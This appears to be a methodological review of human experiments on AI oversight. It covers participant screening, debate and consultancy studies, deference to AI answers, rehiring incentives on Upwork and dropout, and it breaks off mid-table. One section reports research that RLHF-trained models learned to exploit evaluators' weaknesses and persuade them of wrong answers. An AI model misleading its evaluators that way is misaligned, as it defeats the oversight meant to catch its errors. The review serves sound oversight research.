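A screening test could instead measure how well people tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, with equal numbers of each so that always accepting the AI's answer does no better than guessing. People who know the subject would still do well, so the researchers could screen on one subject, such as surgery, and run the experiment on another, such as contract law. This works only if the ability carries over between subjects, which *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists as an open question.

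### Deciding before or after seeing the scores

Bowman and colleagues describe excluding the two participants in response to the scores rather than under a rule set beforehand. Participants also answered the unaided questions last, so the scores with the model already existed by the time anyone could identify the two outliers.

Researchers who decide on exclusions after seeing the scores could choose the ones that improve their result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments that randomly assign people access to AI, lists this freedom among the threats to a study's statistical conclusions when researchers have not specified their choices in advance. There is no sign that Bowman and colleagues abused this freedom. They disclosed both exclusions along with the scores, and the two people stood out so clearly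 that most reasonable rules would have excluded them.

Always dropping the top scorer biases the result a little, even if the researcher is honest. Suppose five equally able people each have a 57% chance of answering any question correctly. By luck alone, the best of them will score almost six points above 57% on average, which leaves the other four with an expected average about 1.4 points below it. Luck on the unaided questions has no effect on the separate questions answered with the model, so the exclusion adds about 1.4 points to the apparent gain. That is small beside gains of 18 and 28 points, but it would matter in a study looking for an effect of two or three.

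Bowman and colleagues could have written down a rule beforehand, such as excluding anyone whose unaided score beat the model's best. This would have removed both outliers and left no room for choice, but the same scores would still have determined both the exclusions and the baseline. A short test on separate questions before hiring would solve that problem too, since lucky guesses in the test would not affect the baseline. But people who realise that a high score disqualifies them have a reason to answer badly, especially if many hours of paid work depend on it.

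Researchers can also exclude people for their background before anyone answers a question, as Recchia and colleagues first planned to do on Prolific. They can't adjust such a rule to fit the results, but it is crude and would not have excluded someone who is simply good at trivia.

### What the transcripts suggest

Bowman and colleagues thought participants succeeded partly by questioning the model cleverly. In their notes, participants described asking for definitions before the question itself, or resetting the conversation and putting each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question. They learned to trust the model on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning.

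Recchia and colleagues later analysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation. In 399 conversations about MMLU questions, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when their final answer was right and 5.60 when it was wrong (p = 0.013). Accuracy was highest when they sent no messages. The difference was larger when Bowman and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger model, at 3.61 messages against 5.80. On QuALITY, the averages were almost identical, at 4.53 and 4.54, and the repeat showed no significant difference either.

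Participants would produce this pattern if they answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. They would send few or no messages on the questions they knew and get nearly all of them right. On the others, they would chat for a while and then accept an answer that was often wrong. This strategy would help much less on QuALITY, because participants had no time to read the story and so could rarely know the answer themselves.

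A rough calculation shows that the strategy could account for the whole MMLU gain. Suppose that participants know some of the answers and guess among the four options otherwise. To score 57.2% alone, they must know about 42.9% of the answers. If they defer on the other 57.1%, and the model gets 57.2% of those right, their accuracy with the model is

0.429 + 0.571 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756.

The participants actually scored 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, but participants scored 76.8%, almost five points higher, so they may have done something more useful there than deferring to the model, such as checking its quotations against the story.

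The close match on MMLU is partly luck, since a score on 100 questions can easily be off by several points. The model probably also does worse on questions that people find hard. If it got only half of those right, the strategy would score 71%, and participants would have needed some skill in questioning to reach 75%.

#### Why this is not proof

The difficulty of the questions could also explain why long conversations went with wrong answers. Suppose people get 95% of easy questions right after a couple of messages. On hard questions they would get 40% right by deferring, but a long cross-examination raises this to 55%. Long conversations would then go with wrong answers even though they helped. Difficulty could likewise explain why participants who reset the conversation at least once were less likely to be right, since people presumably reset it when they already had doubts.

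The statistical evidence is also weaker than 399 conversations would usually provide. They all came from four people answering the same 100 questions, but the tests treat them as independent. A single participant who chatted a lot and scored badly could account for much of the difference. The p-value of 0.013 is therefore probably too small, although the repeat with the stronger model makes a fluke less likely.

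Participants didn't record a guess before they talked to the model, and they answered different questions with and without it, so nobody can tell which answers they already knew. This is the biggest gap in the data. Recchia and colleagues conclude in their extended version that knowledge the model lacked "likely contributed" to the participants' success. That seems fair, because people who knew over 40% of the answers would almost certainly have used that knowledge.

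If this explanation is right, excluding the top scorers didn't solve the problem that worried the researchers. The remaining participants were no better than the model on average, but they could still know many answers that it got wrong. This advantage shrinks as models improve. Once a model knows everything its evaluators know, people who answer the questions they know and defer to it on the rest will score no higher than the model.

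Researchers could deal with this by excluding questions as well as people. If participants answer each question before they see anything from the model, researchers can separately analyze the questions that participants were unsure about or got wrong. A gain over the model on those questions would be much better evidence of oversight, because it could not come from answers the participants already knew.

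## Debate and feedback experiments with differently hired judges

Researchers have also used QuALITY, the story-comprehension test from Bowman and colleagues' study, in four debate experiments published between 2022 and 2024. In each, two debaters with access to a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had seen little or none of the story chose between them. The first two experiments, which used crowdworkers and freelancers as judges, found that the arguments did not help them. The next two, which used university debaters and trained annotators, found that debate did help. Other differences between the experiments explain these results better than the judges' level of commitment does.

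### Four ways of hiring judges

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) recruited judges on Mechanical Turk for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Workers needed a 98% approval rate and 5,000 completed tasks to take the entry test, which had ten questions about five short passages. Of the 400 people who took it, 249 passed the 90% threshold and 194 went on to judge.

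Each judge had 90 seconds to search the story and choose between two answers. The judges rotated through three versions of the task, with different questions in each. In one version they saw only the story, in another they also saw short extracts that freelance writers had picked to support each answer, and in the third they saw the story, the extracts and the writers' arguments.

Judges earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right. At 90 seconds per question and 65% accuracy, this comes to $16.40 an hour. The researchers kept the basic pay low to discourage guessing, but paying by the question also rewards speed. Someone who guessed every 20 seconds would have made about $63 an hour. To prevent this, the researchers made about one task in ten a catch trial with an easy answer and barred anyone who scored below 60% after at least five catch trials. Only 6.2% of workers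 were barred, and the median score on catch trials was 89%, so few people can have been guessing throughout.

The next experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a second round in which other writers replied to the original arguments. The researchers hired judges on Upwork, where they expected people to be more likely to finish a whole batch of work. The application included writing a short persuasive story about the applicant's favourite fruit. The researchers hired 32 of the 144 applicants, preferring teachers, writers and lawyers, and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. They don't report whether any of the 16 dropped out, but the degrees of freedom in their main statistical test would normally mean that it included 13 judges, so three may have left or supplied incomplete data.

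The 19 participants in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) were employees of New York University, not workers hired through a platform. They included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team. Everyone could serve as both debater and judge. They earned an hourly wage regardless of their scores, competed on leaderboards, and met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong. One drawback is that the members of the research team knew what the experiment was testing and might have judged debates more carefully without meaning to.

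Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) recruited 30 people for *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* through Pareto, an annotation platform that finds workers by referral. After a training phase, the researchers kept 21 of them based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. In the final test, each judge received 47 questions to complete over four weeks. The researchers collected 953 of the 987 possible judgments, so attrition in this phase can hardly have affected the result.

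Selecting judges by how much they agree with one another does not require knowing the right answers, so a company could use it on the difficult questions for which it wants oversight. But if a persuasive wrong argument fools most judges, the few who see through it will agree less with the others and may be removed.

| Experiment | Judges | Screening and training | Time and pay | Left or removed | Accuracy |
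|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | 194 Mechanical Turk workers | Past approvals and reading test; feedback after each answer | 90 seconds per question; $16.40 an hour at 65% accuracy | 6.2% barred; dropouts not reported | 68–72% with arguments, 72–74% with extracts only |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | 16 Upwork freelancers | Written application; best half of pilot group | Up to five minutes per judgment; basic pay and total hours not reported | 16 not kept after pilot; later dropouts not reported | 72% with arguments, 75% with extracts only |
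| Michael and colleagues | 19 university employees, mostly student debaters | Debating experience; regular feedback sessions | February to August 2023; hourly wage | Participants changed during the study | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 annotators from Pareto | Training, then selection by agreement and explanations | Over 1,000 hours in total | 9 of 30 removed | Debate 88%, consultancy 78% |

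The ranges in the first row cover three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers picked the wrong answer. The figures in the second row come from judgments made after both rounds and before the researchers increased the reward for abstaining when unsure.

### Commitment is a poor explanation

The two-round experiment is the clearest counterexample, because its judges had written an application, completed a pilot and finished in the top half, yet the arguments did not make them more accurate. When the researchers made abstaining more rewarding, judges answered correctly 65% of the time with the arguments and 67% without them. Sixteen judges are too few to rule out a small benefit, but there was no sign of a large one.

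Carelessness doesn't explain the one-round result well either. The published data cover 1,472 questions, each judged by three people in each version, or about 4,400 judgments per version. The difference between two versions therefore has a standard error of about one percentage point, or somewhat more because the same workers answered many questions. If only a third of workers were careful, and the arguments raised their accuracy by ten points without affecting the others, overall accuracy should have risen by about three points. Instead, adding arguments to the extracts lowered it by two to five points.

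The arguments might have misled careless workers enough to cancel the benefit for careful ones. This would fit the suggestion in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability. But workers who said they read the arguments were not significantly more or less accurate than those who said they ignored them, and workers who spent longer on each question did no better.

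Michael and colleagues also tested debates between two copies of GPT-4, with judges from the same pool. These judges scored 78% with debate and 80% with consultancy, so committed judges were not enough to give debate an advantage. The researchers suspect that the debaters were the reason. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and it was bad at defending wrong answers, which made consultancy easier to judge.

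The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. Debate was ten points better than consultancy with human debaters and two points worse with GPT-4, a gap of 12 points. Treating the judgments as independent, its standard error is

√(0.84 × 0.16/154 + 0.74 × 0.26/96 + 0.78 × 0.22/87 + 0.80 × 0.20/76) ≈ 0.083,

or about eight points, for a p-value of roughly 0.15. The researchers also introduced consultancy and the AI debaters several months into the study, when the group of participants had changed.

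In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate helped even when a language model served as the judge. Accuracy was 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy. Boredom and haste can't explain that difference in a language model, so the benefit of debate doesn't necessarily depend on unusually dedicated human judges.

### What else differed between the experiments

The experiments compared debate with different alternatives. In both experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges in the comparison condition saw the extracts chosen by the writers on both sides, but not their arguments. The later experiments compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser could leave out any contrary evidence. Arguments may add little to evidence from both sides even if two opposing advisers are far better than one unreliable adviser, so the results of all four experiments could be correct, whoever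 the judges were.

Khan and colleagues found that when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, verified quotations alone produced higher accuracy than quotations and arguments together, because free-form text made it easier to defend wrong answers. This resembles the earlier finding that extracts helped people and arguments did not. If the researchers had used a quotations-only baseline for their human judges, they might have reported that the arguments did not help or even reduced accuracy. Most of the human judges who answered a survey said they relied mainly on quotations.

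Access to the story probably mattered too. Parrish and colleagues let judges search it for 90 seconds in the first experiment and up to five minutes in the second. In the later experiments, judges saw only what the debaters quoted. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debate and so pay little attention to the arguments, whereas judges without the story have to rely on the debate. Khan and colleagues' judges were 60% accurate when given only the question and the two answers, which left far more room for improvement.

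The debaters included freelance writers, competitive student debaters and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. Their human judges were less accurate with weaker debaters based on GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1. That test used different questions, but it is still better evidence about the debaters than a comparison between separate studies. All these models are now several generations old.

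The number of rounds seems less important. The first experiment used one round and the second used two. Michael and colleagues let judges extend the debates, which averaged 2.7 rounds with human debaters and 3.8 with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues used three rounds, but when they varied the number with a language model as judge, accuracy was highest after one or two. Human judges in the same study were equally accurate whether they could question the debaters or just read a finished transcript, so the chance to ask questions probably doesn't explain the later successes.

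### How to isolate the judges' part

Since finished transcripts work about as well as live debates, researchers could show the same transcripts to different groups of judges. They might recruit one group on Prolific and another from trained annotators, then randomly assign half of each group to debate and half to consultancy. Everyone would answer the same questions under the same time limit. If commitment makes debate work, the trained annotators should show a larger advantage of debate over consultancy, not just higher scores overall.

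Testing whether debate helps trained annotators more than crowdworkers requires a fairly large experiment. Suppose that debate raises accuracy by ten percentage points for trained annotators and not at all for crowdworkers, with accuracy of around 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 500 judgments for each of the four combinations of judge and protocol. The total of 2,000 is about twice what Khan and colleagues collected in their final test, and researchers would need even more because each judge answers many questions.

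The two groups would also differ in education, pay and experience, so the experiment could not show which of these mattered. Researchers could study screening more cheaply by inviting everyone who takes the screening task, whatever their result, and checking whether debate helps the people they would normally reject. Khan and colleagues removed nine judges whose results would have been useful for this. Researchers could study training or pay by randomly varying it among people hired the same way.

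### Experiments published in 2026

The QuALITY experiments provide little evidence about judges who start with a firm opinion, because the stories are fictional and obscure. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. More recent experiments have covered harder cases.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) covers ten scientific and technological discoveries. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards (p = 0.028). Unlike Bowman and colleagues, the researchers recorded the judges' answers before the debate, so the rise is evidence that the judges learned something from the debates. They might have learned as much from a single adviser.

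The gain of 16 points is encouraging, but the final accuracy is far below the 84% and 88% on QuALITY. A judge can easily confirm that a quotation comes from a story, but may need expertise to check a claim about a scientific discovery. Accuracy on related subtopics rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which the researchers report as a carried-over benefit, but with a p-value of 1.0 the rise is no real evidence of one. When weaker language models acted as judges, the effects ranged from significant improvement to lower accuracy, so the success of automated judges on QuALITY does not hold generally.

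The other experiment, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used judges from Prolific, who had to decide which side was accusing the real culprit in a story. Its title states the researchers' conclusion. To discourage careless judging, the researchers had participants pass a comprehension check, complete a practice round with feedback, and wait a minimum time on every turn of the debate. They excluded 31 of the 400 people who finished, either for failing a check on the story or for reading faster than 400 words a minute.

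These measures show that casually recruited participants can read carefully, although someone can wait for a timer without thinking about the text. The exclusions could also bias the results. Participants took the story check after giving their verdict, so a confusing debate could have made attentive people fail it. A comparison between more and less confusing debates would then exclude different kinds of people from each group.

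More committed judges might resist such biases better, but commitment alone is unlikely to be enough. Recchia and colleagues point out that even highly trained judges may assume a model is competent because they think nobody would pay them to evaluate an incompetent one.

### Whom the judges represent

Experiments with lay freelancers may understate how well oversight could work, because an AI company could hire people who know the subject and spend months training them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* made the early case for choosing judges by ability rather than availability. Michael and colleagues similarly propose training AI debaters by hiring skilled judges who are not experts in the subject, giving them continuous feedback, and using their verdicts to train an AI judge. A company might then need only a modest number of excellent judges.

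There is some evidence that people differ in their ability to judge debates. In the statistical model fitted by Michael and colleagues, a judge one standard deviation above average would be right in about 90% of human debates, and one a standard deviation below in about 79%. Their two best judges got all 36 of their debates right, but this could easily be luck. If each judged 18 debates, a judge with the average accuracy of 84% would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record, and the study had 19 judges.

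#### How much better judges could improve the results

The researchers' analyses of judges' mistakes allow a rough estimate of how much greater attention could improve accuracy. Michael and colleagues attributed 38% of wrong verdicts in human debates partly to the judge's inattention. Since 16% of verdicts were wrong, perfect attention would have raised accuracy by at most about six percentage points. The corresponding figure for consultancy is about five points. The same calculation for Khan and colleagues' results gives three points for debate and a little over two for consultancy. Greater attention would therefore have raised accuracy somewhat but barely changed the difference between debate and consultancy.

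These judges were already a select group, so ordinary crowdworkers would presumably have more to gain. The calculation also covers only improvements in attention. Skill in questioning might matter much more, especially in consultancy. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of mistaken consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. These cases make up about 16% of all consultancies. If expert questioners could judge most of them correctly, consultancy would be about as accurate as debate, and better judges would make debate less valuable. This may be too optimistic, because the judges often asked for the missing evidence and didn't get it. In some consultancies, a language model asked the questions, so a more skilled human judge could not have asked better ones.

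Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments on people working with an AI. When people alone were better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both, but when the AI was better, the combination usually did worse than the AI alone. Experiments with lay freelancers may therefore understate how well a doctor could check a mediocre medical model today. But scalable oversight is mainly about models that surpass the doctor too, and for those a layperson checking a moderately good model may be the closer comparison.

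#### The case for ordinary contract workers

The opposing argument is that experiments should reflect who provides human feedback now. AI developers get much of it from contract workers, through firms such as Surge AI, which supplied Bowman and colleagues' participants. If these workers sometimes hurry or defer to the model, the model learns partly from hurried and deferential judgments. Removing such workers from an experiment would make the oversight look better than it is in practice.

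Evaluators' weaknesses matter because training can teach a model to exploit them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examines models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model to earn higher grades. The researchers conclude that an imperfect training reward led the models to exploit these weaknesses and persuade evaluators of wrong answers.

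Another version of the experiment rewarded the question-answering model only for correct answers and the programming model only for programs that passed every test. Both models became more accurate, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the explanations were generally unconvincing, so people often chose "unsure". Approval was evidently a poor measure of correctness, since people could accept persuasive wrong answers and hesitate over badly explained right ones.

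A small group of excellent overseers would not fix this if most of the training feedback still came from ordinary workers. Contract workers are therefore the right people to study for claims about feedback as companies now collect it. A trained group is more informative about what a company could achieve by investing in oversight, provided that the company would select and train people in the same way.

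Most of the freelancers in these experiments are not representative of ordinary contract workers. The two-round experiment kept 16 of 144 applicants, or 11%, and Khan and colleagues removed almost a third of a group that had already come through referrals. The one-round experiment was less selective, but it still required thousands of approved tasks and a high score on a reading test. If ordinary workers are less careful than these freelancers, the results overstate the quality of feedback from ordinary workers, even if they understate what experts could do.

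Working conditions differ as well. A participant in a fifteen-minute study gets paid and probably never hears from the researchers again. Someone with a labelling contract may hope to keep it for months, which could make her more careful or more reluctant to disagree with the AI.

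## An Upwork experiment on how the hope of more work changes reliance on AI

Freelancers who hope for more work may also become less willing to agree with an AI, at least when the client can see how often they agree. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this with 450 Upwork freelancers, who all knew that a good evaluation could lead to a second job at double the pay. The paper's 2025 version has the same main results.

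The experiment was about productivity rather than oversight, but its main measure, how often people change an answer to match the AI's, is close to a measure of deference.

### The job and the three groups

Almog posted the job in July 2025 under a company name, BuildingAI. He hired people in the United States who had experience with data annotation or similar work, and 81% of them had already earned more than $100 on Upwork. The job took about half an hour and paid $10, close to these freelancers' usual rate of about $20 an hour.

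Each worker saw 50 blurred photographs and chose one of 16 categories for each, such as bicycle, bear or oven. After each choice, the AI gave its own answer, and if the two differed, the worker could keep her answer or switch. She knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

The instructions explained that BuildingAI would invite 30% of workers back for a similar job at $20, guided by scores from a human resources (HR) specialist. Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups of 150, which differed in what they read about the specialist:

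- The first group read that the specialist would see only the percentage of final answers that were correct.
- The second group read that the specialist would also see how often each worker had changed an answer after seeing the AI's.
- The third group read the same as the second, plus an assurance that the specialist knew all the workers had good records on Upwork.

All three groups read that the specialist would judge who was likely to be most accurate in another session of the same AI-assisted task.

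The experiment measures the effect of letting someone who influences rehiring see how much workers rely on AI. It does not measure the effect of hoping for a second job, since every participant could hope for one.

### Less reliance and lower accuracy

The table combines the second and third groups, which behaved almost identically. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Reliance hidden | Change when visible | 95% interval |
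|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | −4.3 points | −7.0 to −1.6 |
| Switched, only where the AI disagreed | 64.0% | −8.0 points | −12.3 to −3.7 |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | +0.8 points | −1.6 to 3.2 |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | −2.7 points | −4.3 to −1.1 |
| Time on first answer | 21.3 seconds | +2.1 seconds | −0.1 to 4.3 |

Workers whose reliance was visible did not make up for switching less by rejecting mainly the AI's mistakes. The AI's help raised accuracy by 23.8 points when reliance was hidden and by 20.3 points when it was visible. When Almog cancelled a random 14% of the switches in the hidden group's data, the gain fell to 20.4 points. Visibility therefore had about the same effect on accuracy as ignoring some of the AI's advice at random.

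Missing data can't explain these results. One worker withdrew their data after learning about the research. The other 449 could have given 22,450 answers, and the analysis covers 22,398 of them. Almog doesn't mention anyone quitting partway through the job.

### Why the workers switched less

In Almog's model, a worker who wants only to be accurate should switch to the AI's answer whenever she is less than 85% sure of her own. If she expects the specialist to rate her lower for relying on the AI, she should switch only when she is quite unsure.

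At the start of the second job, 93 people from the two visible groups scored profiles of other returning workers, and they earned more if the worker they were paired with did well. On average, they added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and deducted 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance. Three extra switches therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. In the model, a penalty of this size lowers the threshold from 85% to 49%. Someone who is 60% sure of her answer would switch if her reliance was hidden and keep her answer if it was visible. Keeping it makes her less accurate but could improve her chances of being rehired.

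Almog treats the penalty as evidence of a stigma against using AI, but it could also reflect a reasonable inference. If two workers both finish with 80% accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more right unaided. Accuracy on 50 images has a standard error of almost six points, so an evaluator might use reliance as another clue to ability. Telling evaluators to judge expected accuracy doesn't rule this out. Workers may also have wondered why BuildingAI would show the specialist a figure that didn't matter.

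After the image task, workers chose one of three statements to end the public feedback on their Upwork profiles. The statement about confidence in their own judgement was chosen by 11.9% of the first group, compared with 25.8% of the others. This is some evidence for Almog's conclusion that workers feared looking unsure of themselves. However, the instructions for the visible groups also warned that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which may have caused part of the shift.

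The assurance about workers' good records made no clear difference. Almog had expected it to limit the fall in reliance, but reliance fell by 4.6 points with it and 4.0 points without it. The comparison is too imprecise to rule out that the assurance made the fall about two points smaller. Some workers said it made them think the specialist would expect more of them.

#### The same effect without a second job

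People may rely less on AI when they know someone will look at how they used it, even without the hope of more work. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, gave the same task to 220 people on Prolific, with no second job on offer. Everyone was to join a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus. Half knew that the researcher would also compare their use of the AI with the average. That half relied on the AI 4.5 points less (standard error 2.1), and their final accuracy was 2.7 points lower (standard error 1.1).

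These effects are nearly the same size as those on Upwork, but a live call with a researcher probably creates more pressure than an anonymous profile. The advertisement mentioned the call, so the sample may also have been unusually comfortable with scrutiny. Eight people finished the images but didn't join the call.

Looking independent also cost participants very little money. The bonus depended on one randomly chosen image, so a drop of 2.7 percentage points in accuracy cost them about 14 cents on average. People might behave differently for larger rewards, such as the $15 per correct answer that Recchia and colleagues paid in their second wave.

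### What freelancers might want an oversight researcher to see

Freelancers on Upwork have good reason to care about a client's opinion, because client feedback affects their Job Success Score. The score also reflects the reasons past contracts ended and long-term relationships with clients. Jobs with higher earnings affect the score more, according to Upwork's *What should I know about my Job Success Score JSS*, so an $840 contract to evaluate AI answers could matter far more to a freelancer's reputation than a $10 job. A client who keeps coming back is valuable even if she never leaves feedback, because Upwork assumes long-term relationships are positive, according to its *Job Success insights*.

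Recchia and colleagues could also see how much each of their freelancers relied on the AI. If these freelancers reacted like Almog's workers, they trusted the AI even more than the results suggest.

But they may have guessed differently about what the client wanted. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed and surveyed freelancers about using AI, and also surveyed clients. Without explicit guidance, freelancers inferred what was acceptable from job postings, deadlines and pay. Clients disagreed, with 39% wanting freelancers to use AI as much as possible and 14% discouraging it entirely. In an oversight study, one freelancer might think that AI safety researchers want her to find mistakes, while another who has read that the AI is usually right might think they want her to agree with it.

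#### How this could distort a result

Suppose an AI is right on 75% of two-option questions, and evaluators accept 90% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70%, and they catch 10% of the AI's errors. Now suppose they worry about looking dependent on the AI and accept only 82% of each. Their accuracy falls to 66%, but they catch 18% of the errors. A study that reported only the errors caught would make oversight look almost twice as effective, although the evaluators had become no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can avoid this mistake by also reporting how many right answers evaluators reject.

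A comparison between two protocols is safer because any effect of being watched should be similar in both groups. The effect becomes a problem if one protocol makes reliance more visible, for example by asking only one group to justify each answer it accepts.

#### Would it happen in long evaluation work?

There is good evidence that making people's reliance on AI visible changes their behaviour on a short, simple task, since both experiments found this effect in randomly assigned groups. Extending the finding to weeks of checking legal or medical answers is an inference. The effect on Upwork stayed steady across the 50 images, but half an hour is too short to show whether people stop worrying about appearances once they know a client.

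The effect on accuracy could go the other way on tasks where extra effort helps more. Effort does little to help someone judge a blurred photograph, and in the Prolific experiment, taking ten seconds longer was associated with accuracy about two points lower. But an evaluator with twenty minutes to research a contract law question might respond to scrutiny by searching harder and find an error she would otherwise have missed.

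Another problem with recruiting from earlier rounds is that returning participants may have learned what gets people invited back. Rehiring people for accuracy can also favour those who defer to the AI. Suppose the AI gets exactly 36 of 48 questions right, and researchers invite back everyone who gets at least 36 right. Someone who accepts every AI answer always qualifies. An evaluator who checks each answer independently and has a 75% chance of being right on each qualifies a little under 60% of the time.

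### Keeping the benefits of repeat hiring

Repeat hiring has advantages. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier research finding that good relationships between clients and freelancers improve retention and save the cost of finding new people. Of the 140 people Almog invited back, 135 accepted within a week. This is weak evidence of loyalty, however, because the second job paid about twice their usual rate.

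A client may also get more effort by giving workers a reason to care about the work. Burbano (2019), in *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good*, found that a message about the employer's charitable giving made workers on two online labour platforms more willing to do extra work. An oversight study could similarly explain why the research matters, though this might also reveal which result the researchers hope for.

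To keep these advantages, researchers could copy the conditions of Almog's first group. The person who decides on rehiring would not see how often participants agreed with the AI, and participants would know this from the start. A colleague could hold the reliance data until the invitations had gone out. Telling participants that only accuracy counts is probably not enough, because the workers whose reliance was visible had read almost exactly that.

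Researchers could instead base invitations on whether participants finish the questions and follow the procedure, and promise explicitly that agreeing or disagreeing with the AI makes no difference. Participants may still misunderstand this, as Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers consistently misread how much AI use clients' written policies allowed. A short comprehension question would therefore be worthwhile.

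Having an AI judge the work would hide freelancers' reliance on AI from the client, but it would also affect how they work. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) found that people who expected an AI evaluator produced more work than those who expected a human, but the quality was lower for a given quantity. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models.

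Researchers can also rehire workers partly by chance. Almog gave workers in the lowest-scoring tenth of each group a 22% chance of an invitation, rising to 40% for the highest-scoring tenth, so the returning workers were not just the best performers. Because he knew each worker's chance, he could in principle weight the returning workers to represent the original sample, counting a worker with a 22% chance as about 4.5 people and one with a 40% chance as 2.5. This weighting works well only if nearly everyone invited accepts.

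A fairly small study could also test how visibility affects long evaluation work. Researchers could randomly tell half of their evaluators that whoever decides on rehiring will see their reliance on the AI, and tell the other half that it will stay hidden. Evaluators' scores in the Upwork study by Recchia and colleagues had a standard deviation of about five points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 54 people per group, almost exactly the number in that study, for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-point difference in accuracy. They could use the same people to compare two protocols by randomly assigning the protocol separately from the message about rehiring.

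## Dropout in studies with several sessions

Participants have many chances to leave a study that runs for weeks, and those who finish may differ from those who started. This can bias a comparison between protocols if people leave after random assignment, or if they complete one session but miss the later one in which researchers measure the outcome.

Oversight experiments rarely report when participants dropped out. The most useful figures come from related studies in which people argued with a chatbot, wrote with AI or did small tasks on their phones every day.

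### How many people leave

Dropout can vary widely even between similar studies on the same platform. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested whether a short warning makes people harder for a chatbot to persuade. They ran two experiments on CloudResearch Connect, a recruitment platform similar to Prolific. In each, 13% to 15% of recruits failed a check or left before random assignment. After assignment, 1% left the first experiment and 10% left the second. The reason is unclear, since both required a conversation of at least three exchanges.

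Technical demands can make losses much larger. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked people on Prolific to talk aloud with an AI about feminism for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. Of the 870 people who passed the first attention check, 254 are missing from the final analysis. Of these, 107 never opened the web application and 92 opened it but had no conversation.

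A study can lose about half of its participants over a gap of only three days. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) paid people on Prolific £20 an hour to write two workplace briefs with AI. One group had on-screen controls to help them set goals and divide up the first task. Of the 342 people who entered, 297 gave usable data for both briefs. Only 159 came back three days later for a short memory survey, although the researchers offered 20 prizes of about £30 to people who returned.

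Turner, Eberz and Martinovic (2021), in *Daily Turking*, enrolled 187 Mechanical Turk workers to do about four minutes of scrolling and swiping on an iPhone every day for 31 days. Only 36.8% completed every day, but 68.4% completed more than three-quarters of the days. Of the 118 people who missed at least one day, 46 missed at least the last three days of the study.

| Study | Lost before random assignment | Lost after assignment | Lost between sessions |
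|---|---|---|---|
| Orchinik and Rand, first experiment | 348 of 2,361 (15%) | 21 of 2,013 (1%) | One session |
| Orchinik and Rand, second experiment | 204 of 1,555 (13%) | 135 of 1,351 (10%) | One session |
| Frantzi and colleagues | 212 of 1,082 (20%) | 254 of 870 (29%) | One session |
| Kewenig and colleagues | 45 of 342 (13%) before and after assignment combined | Included in previous figure | About half missed the follow-up |
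| Turner and colleagues | No full count | No separate count | 63% missed at least one of 31 days |
| Recchia and colleagues, wave 1 | Not reported | 3 of 70 (4%), timing not stated | Not reported separately |

The Upwork study by Recchia and colleagues had low dropout by comparison, even though it lasted several weeks. Its freelancers had passed a screening task and had individual contracts worth at least $840, either of which could explain this.

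Studies can also lose data when participants don't answer every question. Recchia and colleagues excluded nine people from their second planned analysis who had not answered questions about their professional background or English. That is three times as many people as left wave 1. The exclusions affect the analysis in which the guidelines appeared to do significant harm, but not the simpler comparison of accuracy.

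### How equal dropout rates can produce a false effect

Suppose researchers assign 100 evaluators to work with research guidelines and 100 to work without them. Half of each group are careful and would score 80%, while the other half hurry and would score 60%. The guidelines don't affect anyone's accuracy.

Twenty people leave each group. In the group without guidelines, hurried people get bored and leave. In the group with guidelines, the people who leave are careful ones who read all the extra material and realise that the pay per question is poor, while the hurried people ignore the guidelines and stay.

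| | Without guidelines | With guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | 50 careful, 50 hurried | 50 careful, 50 hurried |
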